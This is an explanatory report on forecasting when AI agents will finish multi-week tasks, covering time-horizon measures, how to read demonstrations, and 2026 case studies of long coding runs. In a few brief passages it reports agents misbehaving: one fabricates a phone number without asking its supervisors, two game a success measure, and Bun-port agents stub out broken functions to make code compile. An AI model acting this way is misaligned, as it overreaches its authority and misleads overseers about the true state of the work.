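# Forecasting when AI agents will handle multi-week tasks: demonstrations and trend models

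## The question and the two kinds of evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a message, an agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes the job or gives up. Software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop by passing commands to the tools, keeping notes and recovering from crashes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness. The broader definition is more useful for forecasting, because the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness, and customers get the model and harness together.

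The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish has grown quickly. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that leading models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a person 50 minutes. By November 2026 the figure was about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. This growth has led to interest in when agents will handle work that takes a skilled person several weeks.

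Much of that interest comes from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites economic models in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* in which agents that automate AI research compress many years of progress into months. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Security agencies are also interested, because an attacker who can hand weeks of work to an agent needs fewer experts. The UK's AI Security Institute found that one model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports.

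Employers have the simpler worry of supervising agents. Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed agent runs, most of them far shorter than a week. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was two thirds of the run's length. If that pattern carries over to a three-week project, the manager would learn of the mistake two weeks after it happened.

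### Task length, running time and activity

Reports about long agent runs mix up three quantities. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for a task, however long the agent takes. Running time is the clock time the agent spends on the task. Activity is anything that can be counted during the run, such as steps, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), or agents.

The time horizon, the best-known measure in the field, is a measure of task length. It is the task length at which an agent is estimated to succeed at a stated rate, 50% unless another rate is given. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The name "autonomy time", which Chen and colleagues list as another term for the same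 metric, invites that misreading.

One experiment shows how much the quantities can differ. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. It then kept checking for Apple's decision, which came ten days later. The experiment cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and about $975 to checking for the decision.

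The agent ran autonomously for ten days and used many tokens. But a developer would probably need a day or two to build such an app and complete its paperwork, and would do other work while Apple reviewed it. The agent therefore did less than a week of human labor in those ten days.

A task can easily be made longer by adding waiting time but no work. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in which an agent watches a website for some event, and a single setting extends the wait so that a task lasts anywhere from ten minutes to any length. At 40 minutes, agents that slept and checked the page at intervals cost $4.65, compared with $0.48 for agents with a tool that woke them when the page changed. The agents that checked at intervals also finished fewer tasks, 56% compared with 69%.

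Agents may achieve little more by working longer, even when a user asks them to. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The shortest and longest periods produced the same score on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and the longest produced a higher score on only about a quarter. In 14 of 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent appeared to finish and then sat idle.

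How much an agent does can be similarly misleading. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed a coworker's answer, sent the question to the wrong person, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. They also point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long log may come from failures rather than a demanding task. Adding up the work of many agents can also mislead. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is one that nobody can trivially split, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals the next fault.

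Ordinary reporting blurs the distinction between effort and output. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its agents put in 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. Effort is an input, and the ratio doesn't show how much effort a person would have needed to get the same results.

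### Fixing the terms

A phrase like "multi-week autonomous agent" can have any of these meanings. It also leaves open who decides whether an agent qualifies, so a forecaster needs terms that an outsider can apply. When OpenAI reported in September 2026 on its progress toward automated research, Gear Live (2026) objected that one company had chosen the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. OpenAI's definition covered well-defined tasks lasting a few days, with a person directing.

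In this report, a multi-week task is one that takes a skilled person at least 80 hours, or two working weeks. The other usual choices are 40 hours, a single working week, and 167 hours, the working month that METR (2026) uses in a note on the limits of time horizons. Eighty hours is the lowest of these figures that fits the word "weeks", and the best models already stand at about 40. The choice matters less than one might expect, because going from 40 to 167 hours takes only a little over two doublings of the time horizon. If the horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, choosing 167 hours over 40 makes the forecast date about seven and a half months later. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025, the difference is over fourteen months.

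A task's length depends on who does it. Researchers get task lengths from a human baseline, the measured times and results of people who attempted the same task. METR's baseline workers are skilled professionals, but they start each task with little background, so they probably take longer than someone who knows the project. A task that takes a newcomer eighty hours may take that person much less.

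A 50% success rate is practical to measure but says little about whether work can be delegated to an agent. It is also ambiguous, because the agent could be finishing half the tasks every time or every task half the time. METR found a mixture for tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest, so a second attempt helps only with the last group. METR's note adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly and results are hard to verify. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very diverse tasks at each length. For 80-hour tasks, timing one person on each would take 24,000 hours, or twelve working years. An 80% success rate is a compromise that would be feasible to test.

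The kind of task probably matters most. A checkable task has a result that a computer can test quickly and automatically, such as whether a program compiles or a proof passes a checker. A judgment-heavy task, such as choosing a research direction, has no quick, clear test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and included judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the findings that METR employees considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

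Success rates vary by task, even within one company's technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks (standard tests) are 33 times the horizon OpenAI recorded on its own work. If that is roughly right, a forecast that doesn't specify the kind of task could be off by years.

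Whether to allow a team of agents matters less when the task cannot be trivially split. But a person who divides a project among fifty agents has already done some of the hardest work. A sensible rule would allow helpers that the agent starts itself, but not a division of labor that a person designed.

Forecasters must also decide which human help counts against an agent. The App Store agent needed five interventions. Apple's rules or a software crash forced four of them, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of credentials it had already received. A fair assessment would count only the fifth against the agent. Help is common on harder work, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one intervention. Deciding which help to count is harder still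 for work lasting months, because people on long projects also get feedback from managers. METR acknowledges in its note that its tasks don't establish whether a three-year horizon would assume such feedback.

Without a cost limit, developers could make up for an agent's unreliability by paying for many attempts, at least where checking the results is cheap. Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent. Twenty attempts then produce at least one success 88% of the time, and on a checkable task a computer can discard the failed runs.

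Finally, the forecast depends on whether internal models count. Developers have stronger models than they sell, so counting internal ones brings the date forward, but outsiders can inspect less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Public models are easier to test, though METR's list of their time horizons has gaps.

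### An easy and a strict version

These choices combine into many questions. Two of them, one near each end of the range, cover most of what people mean. The easy question is:

> By a given date, will someone have published results in which AI agents finish at least half of a set of 20 or more varied, checkable tasks? Each task must take a skilled newcomer at least 80 hours and be hard to split into independent pieces. The organizers must choose the tasks in advance, take task lengths from a human baseline or experts' written estimates, count one run per task and report every run. Any number of agents may take part, using a public or internal model, at any cost. People may clear obstacles unrelated to the work, such as a login check, if the organizers list each case.

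The strict question is:

> By a given date, will an agent that any customer can buy finish at least 80% of a set of 50 or more tasks that would each take a skilled person who knows the project at least 80 hours? The tasks come from the ordinary work of several organizations, and at least half rely heavily on judgment. The agent may start helper agents, but no person divides the work, helps or gives feedback between the brief and the finished result, except in steps that law or a platform's rules reserve for people. Experts who do not know who did the work decide whether they would accept it from a colleague. An organization independent of the developer chooses the tasks in advance, counts one run per task and reports every run. The total cost, including checking, must be less than the cost of the skilled person's time.

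Both questions set the nominal task length at 80 hours, so a gap between their answers comes from the conditions and from who the person is. Using more tasks makes the measured success rate more precise but takes more human time. With 20 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. With 50 tasks and a true rate of 80%, it is under 6 points, but timing one person on each task takes 4,000 hours.

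### Observed runs and measured trends

One way to approach either question is to look at what agents have already done. A demonstration is a reported single run, or small set of runs, in which agents did a notable piece of work. The App Store experiment is an example. The argument from demonstrations is that whatever agents have done is possible, and that what works today under favorable conditions may soon become common. Kapoor and colleagues defend this argument as a source of early warning, but they acknowledge that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Selection effects, which are distortions caused by how cases were picked, weaken the evidence further. For instance, developers may publish their successes but not their failures.

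The other way is to use a trend model, which is a curve fitted to past measurements of many AI models on the same scale and extended to future dates or to larger amounts of computing power. Cotra (2026) gives a simple example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. Within weeks a new model measured about 12 hours. If growth is superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last, extending the trend at a constant doubling rate predicts growth that is too slow.

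Models based on computing power forecast from training inputs instead of calendar time. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's prediction error to its computing power, data and size. Many use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. To connect prediction error to finished projects, forecasters need another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

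All of these depend on how capability is measured. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that claims of exponential progress assume a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale. Measuring task length in hours avoids part of this objection because every hour is the same length, but a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as difficult. A test also stops being useful at saturation, when the best models solve nearly everything on it and their scores no longer distinguish them.

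A demonstration is evidence that an agent has done something at least once, but it isn't enough to estimate when agents will do something harder. A trend measures a rate of change, so it can be used to estimate when agents will reach an 80-hour horizon before any agent has finished an 80-hour task. The two can therefore seem to conflict even when both are right. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours will still finish some tasks of 80 or 160 hours. A developer who publishes one of those successes has a real multi-week demonstration, even though the answer to the easy question is still no.

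## What a successful run proves and what it leaves open

Suppose a developer announces that its agent has rewritten a program that would take an engineer three weeks. If the account is honest, the model could do that job with that harness and budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound, meaning the system can do at least this much. A single run doesn't establish the agent's success rate. It also doesn't establish the range of tasks the agent can handle, since the agent may fail on another program of the same size.

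A failed run is harder to interpret, because the agent may have had poor tools, poor instructions or too little money. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several. METR reviewed about 150 failures by an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and judged that general improvements to training or the harness could plausibly fix around half. When METR staff removed one type of failure by hand, four of ten failed runs succeeded.

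Small budgets can also make agents look worse than they are. MirrorCode is a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. According to The Decoder, its developers say software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600.

Many published failures also involve models that were already outdated. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. So a headline that AI cannot do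 something may be based on tests of an older model with unknown settings.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which they have tried hard enough. But some failures are still informative. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer a research question from an unpublished machine-learning paper. They did this with two papers, and the original authors firmly rejected both results. Neither agent had spent half its credits, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failures. A different model in a different harness also failed in similar ways on one of the questions. A stronger model might have done better, but the researchers could not test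 Anthropic's strongest, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its AI research abilities.

### What one success says about the success rate

In the simplest case, a developer announces a single attempt in advance and the agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's true success rate on that task. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the probability density of p after the success is 2p, and the mean of p is 2/3. The probability that p is below x is x², so the 5th percentile is √0.05, or about 22%. This result makes a very low success rate unlikely but leaves a wide range possible.

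The 2/3 estimate depends heavily on the uniform prior, which is optimistic for a task that no agent has done before. If a forecaster had expected a success rate of about 10%, as firmly as if they had seen one success in ten earlier attempts, the new success would raise their estimate only to 2/11, or 18%.

Now suppose the developer made 50 attempts and published only a success. If the agent's true success rate is 5%, all 50 attempts fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the developer has at least one success to publish about 92% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, a success is practically certain. The announcement is therefore nearly as likely with a poor agent as with a good one. Under the uniform prior, it raises the mean estimate from 50% to 51% and the 5th percentile from 5% to 7%, so the forecaster learns almost nothing about the success rate. If the developer had disclosed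 that only one of the 50 attempts succeeded, the mean would be about 4%.

The number of attempts matters more than how impressive the result looks. An impressive result shows that the agent completed a hard task, but an agent that succeeds 5% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time can both produce it. Only the number of attempts helps to tell them apart. The best of 50 runs will also look better than a typical run.

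Even if nobody hides anything, fifty teams can each try once, and only the team that succeeds has something to announce. Mathematics has unusually good records of such attempts, thanks to the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of AI attempts on them showed a success rate of one to two percent in early 2026. At 2%, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one solution 87% of the time. Epoch AI, which describes announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", later tested five AI systems with a fixed budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none.

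The calculations above assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real agents succeed more consistently on some tasks than on others. Kundu's *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (2026) explains that Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades agents on the records they leave in a company's systems and checks whether they can succeed twenty times in a row. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* gives Microsoft's results for 507 business workflows. The strongest model passed 65% of them on the first try and 25% on all twenty tries. If the model had the same 65% chance on every try at every workflow, it would have passed almost none of them all twenty times. So when this model passes a randomly chosen workflow once, the chance that it would pass all twenty tries is roughly two in five. A forecaster can't apply that figure to a published demonstration, because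 developers don't choose those at random.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

The number of attempts comes first because calculating a success rate requires it. The later questions cover what the agent itself did and how much human work it replaced.

1. How many attempts were there? The count should include pilot runs, other models and tasks that the developer gave up on. Kirgis and colleagues disclose five runs, two of them pilots. They contrast this with developers who send AI-written papers to conferences, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances.

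2. Who wrote the specification? A detailed specification may already contain the hardest decisions. In the research trial, the original authors supplied a question without hinting at promising approaches. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. With a plan that said which experiments to run and on what data, they might have produced much better papers, but the authors would have done more of the research.

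3. Did tests or a reference program exist? With good tests, an agent can find out that it is wrong and try again, so it can make progress without much judgment. The research agents had only AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed a new approach.

4. How often did people step in? A hint at the right moment can supply the one step the agent couldn't take. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents gamed the measure of success. With human guidance, one of them succeeded.

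5. Was the solution in the training data? An agent may simply remember the answer, and then its success reveals little about new work. MirrorCode uses open-source programs, which models have probably seen in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on programs that showed signs of memorization. It concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. Agents can also find answers online. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems, listed as open on a website, whose solutions were already in the literature.

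6. Who judged the quality? Passing tests is easier than producing work that a colleague would accept. In an experiment by METR (2025), an agent's code passed the project maintainers' own tests on 38% of software issues. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge. Outside approval isn't always a high bar either. Apple accepted the breathing-exercise app from the App Store experiment even though its sound switch did nothing.

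7. What did it cost? The price of a success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate, plus the cost of checking. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, for $251. If only one such run in twenty worked, each success would cost about $5,000. A high cost doesn't show that a task was hard, however. Kapoor and colleagues found that the reported costs of such experiments ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to difficulty.

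8. How did the developer estimate the human time? Usually nobody has done the same job by hand for comparison. Epoch AI believes that rebuilding gotree would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The upper figure is 8.5 times the lower, or about three doublings. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that uncertainty is worth about eleven months of progress. Estimates for long jobs may also be too high, because people with weeks to spend find shortcuts that an estimator doesn't foresee.

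Few announcements answer all eight questions. When an answer is missing, a forecaster should allow for the less flattering possibilities, though the omission isn't evidence of cheating. For example, an announcement that omits the number of attempts supports only the claim that the task is possible.

### What a series of demonstrations can add

A dated series of runs would measure progress well if each leading model got the same new task, budget and number of attempts. The dates when failures turned into successes would then show how quickly agents were improving, at least on that task. Actual series are rarely this well controlled. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money at first and made a weekly profit in a second phase, but the second phase used newer models and more locations, so the improvement has more than one possible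 cause.

In AI Village, several AI models pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The project, which has run since April 2025, calls its events "existence proofs". Kapoor and colleagues note a marked improvement in the models of late 2025, but the goals changed during the run, so the size of the improvement can't be measured from this record.

Comparing agents on different tasks can make progress look like decline. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 got an app into the App Store in an experiment published in May 2026. In August, many of the same researchers reported that a similar agent running the newer Opus 4.8 had failed to produce a publishable paper.

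Publicity usually misleads in the other direction. News coverage favors records, which can only rise, and which would rise even if agents stopped improving, as long as more people tried. Suppose agents succeed at a task 1% of the time every year. If ten people try it in the first year, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If 300 people try it the next year, the chance is about 95%. The task would seem newly achievable, even though the agents had not improved.

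A series of demonstrations can still correct beliefs about what is impossible. If agents keep doing things that a forecaster expected to be years away, the forecaster's model probably underestimates the pace of progress, although the series can't show by how much.

### The case for open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, want researchers to run demonstrations more carefully. They use the term "open-world evaluations" for small trials of long, messy, real-world tasks in which researchers read the agent's logs closely rather than relying on a single score. People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The App Store experiment was the first in their CRUX series, and the research trial followed it.

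They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained on, so scores can rise without a matching gain in real work. Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail at a login check that a person could clear in seconds. A few well-funded runs may be enough to show the most that agents can do, though measuring average performance requires large samples.

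Reading the logs can also reveal behavior that a score would miss. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up without asking its supervisors. Apple approved the app anyway, so a pass-or-fail test would have recorded a success.

The research trial's logs are more useful to a forecaster than the two rejections. The agents debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and completed all the engineering without human help. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents failed at judgment, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five hours. This suggests that agents will complete multi-week engineering projects before they complete research projects of similar length.

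The main objection is that nobody can repeat or compare such trials properly. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this, acknowledging that runs of one agent can differ more than agents differ from each other, so these trials can't rank models reliably. The internet also changes, so a trial repeated a year later is a different test. The samples are tiny too. Under a uniform prior, two failures in two attempts still leave a 5% chance that the true success rate is above 63%.

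The researchers' own views can also affect the result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Their reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or became locked into early conclusions.

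Both groups publish their logs where they can, which partly addresses the worry about bias because outsiders can check the interpretation. Measuring a success rate would require repeating the trials. Expert time is a bigger obstacle to that than model credits, because each paper takes days to review. Twenty runs of the research trial would cost at most $60,000 in credits, plus the rented processors. They would show only how often an agent can answer that one research question, so a forecaster would still need many different tasks.

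## Long agent runs of 2026, examined one by one

During 2026 several companies reported that agents had done software projects that would take people months or years. In two of the largest, agents translated an existing program into another programming language. In two others, they worked from scratch, building a compiler in one and a web browser in the other. The main account of each project comes from someone whose employer makes or sells coding agents, so a failed project might never have been reported.

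### Two translations

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and a rewrite would have taken a small team about a year. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that in May he decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could do it. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier.

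Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and the model wrote the discussion up as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with as many as 64 agents working at once. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the writing took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the project's 11 days therefore went into getting the new program to pass its tests.

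Sumner watched the agents for most of that time and had their instructions changed when something went wrong. Agents sharing a folder began undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins, until he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis by kiriz, traced 88 of nearly 6,800 commits (saved changes) to Sumner's own computer. That count understates his influence, because one changed instruction could affect thousands of later commits.

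The agents had an unusually good way to check their work. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests, which make over a million checks, worked on both versions. The Rust version passed them on every platform before Sumner adopted it. The tests still missed 19 known regressions (new faults in features that used to work), all since fixed. In one, Rust left a debugging check out of the finished program, which also removed a necessary operation inside the check. Sumner estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and would have taken three engineers about a year.

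Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, or roughly four hours for each of the 1,448 files. The project can be counted as a single task, or as 1,448 half-day tasks plus the work of combining the files. The agents translated the files as half-day tasks, but combining them was harder to divide. About 16,000 compiler errors appeared once the agents had separated parts of the code that depended on each other.

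GitHub instead moved its Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding assistant, from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece while colleagues kept adding features. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the work and wrote GitHub's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the new code went in through 128 pull requests (batches of changes that colleagues can review). The port took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub shipped 135 releases during that time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), so serious faults had many chances to surface early.

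GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Milan Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use the runtime. He also points out that no person read all of the new code. Engineer's Codex reports that the port took about $120,000 in model use and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, compared with his estimate of a year or two for a whole team.

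Three weeks is about 120 hours, or just under an hour per pull request, which is very little for a program of this size. But those 120 hours of an expert's attention are themselves a multi-week task that the agents didn't do.

### Two programs built from scratch

In February, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a processor can run, and he wanted it to be able to compile Linux. The agents had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

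The average session lasted under three hours, even assuming all 16 agents ran around the clock. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so no single agent worked on the compiler for two weeks, and an agent starting a session had to learn the state of the project from progress notes and test results.

Carlini let the agents choose their own next steps and put most of his effort into their tests and tools. His most important intervention came when they began compiling Linux. Until then, the tests had produced hundreds of separate failures that the agents could divide among themselves, but compiling Linux was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. A failure then pointed to a fault in the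 selected files, so different agents could fix different files.

Carlini lists several serious limits of the compiler. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage is nearly twice the permitted size. Even with every optimization on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limits, but new features and repairs kept breaking features that already worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Simon Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner concluded that agents are automating implementation, which makes design more important.

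Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Giving successive models the same task is close to the controlled comparison a forecaster would want, but Carlini was also improving the tests and harness, so some of the progress may have come from those changes.

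The browser is the hardest of the four to assess. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on it for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In his team's first design, all agents were equal and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks. The team switched to a hierarchy in which planning agents created tasks, workers carried them out and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Agents therefore divided the work themselves, which matters more to the strict question than how much code they wrote.

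Lin calls the agents' progress real and stresses how difficult a browser is to build, but gives no test scores for it. Willison (2026) had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he wrote that he may have been off by three years. But he also described a garbled tab name, unstyled buttons on Google's homepage and a huge plus icon beside one of them. Whether Cursor succeeded depends on what counts as a browser. The agents built one in a week if it only has to draw a simple page mostly right. If people must be able to use it every day, a homepage with misplaced icons is weak evidence of success, and the million lines of code measure only how much the agents wrote.

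### The audit

The table applies the eight questions about demonstrations to the four runs and adds their known defects.

| Question | Bun | Copilot runtime | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One port, with several false starts | One port, in 128 parts | One with Opus 4.6; earlier models did worse | One browser; earlier ways of organizing agents failed |
| Specification | The Zig program and a translation guide | The TypeScript program | Carlini's outline | A broad goal; agents planned the details |
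| Tests or reference program | Both | Both | Both | Public browser tests exist; Lin gives no scores |
| Human help | Supervision for most of 11 days | Three weeks of one engineer's time, plus colleagues | Tests, harness and a way to split up Linux | Repeated redesign of the agent team |
| Solution in training data | No Rust version to copy | No Rust version to copy | Probably saw other compilers | Probably saw other browsers |
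| Judge of quality | Tests, AI reviewers, Sumner | Tests and colleagues | Tests and Carlini; later Lattner | An AI judge; later Willison |
| Cost of model use | $165,000 | $120,000 | Just under $20,000 | No price given |
| Estimated human time | Three engineers for a year | A team for a year or two | No figure | Months for a team |
| Known defects | 19 regressions, since fixed | Nobody read all the code | Slow output; hard to extend | Visible faults on a simple page |

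None of the four gives a success rate or a human baseline. The people who ran the projects estimated how long the work would take a human, and nobody has timed a person doing any of these jobs.

In these runs, much of the software's intended behavior was already specified. In both translations, the old program defined almost everything the new one should do. C compilers and browsers have published standards and test suites, and Willison had expected browser tests to make the job much easier.

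The work could also be divided into parts. The clearest evidence that this matters is that 16 agents stalled on Linux until a person found a way to split the problem. In every case, a person chose the project and decided what would count as finished.

Many multi-week jobs lack these advantages. Engineer's Codex contrasts rewrites with new products, where nobody can look up how an interface should feel or whether a feature needs to exist. In other jobs, a mistake may not be discovered until weeks later, or clients may disagree about what they want. The four runs provide almost no evidence about how agents would handle such jobs.

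One project at OpenAI comes closer to testing this. *Harness engineering* describes an internal product that agents built with no earlier human-written code to work from. After five months it had about a million lines of code. Three engineers directed the agents throughout, for a total of up to 15 months of human work, compared with the three weeks that Toub spent on a program of similar size. The lack of a reference program may explain much of that difference, but the project also started with an older model, GPT-5, and its engineers were also deciding what to build.

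### Counting the failures

MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, resembles these projects, but its results include failures as well as successes. Epoch AI gives the agent a program that it can run but not read, along with documentation and example tests. The agent works without internet access or human help. It has to design a structure for the whole program, whereas Sumner's agents could follow the original program's structure file by file. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. The task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the right output on every test.

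The effect of such a rule is clear from gotree, the toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need at least two weeks to rebuild it, so this is a multi-week task. Opus 4.7's best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark's rule counts that as a failure. A company announcing the same result would surely call it a success, and for most purposes it would be right.

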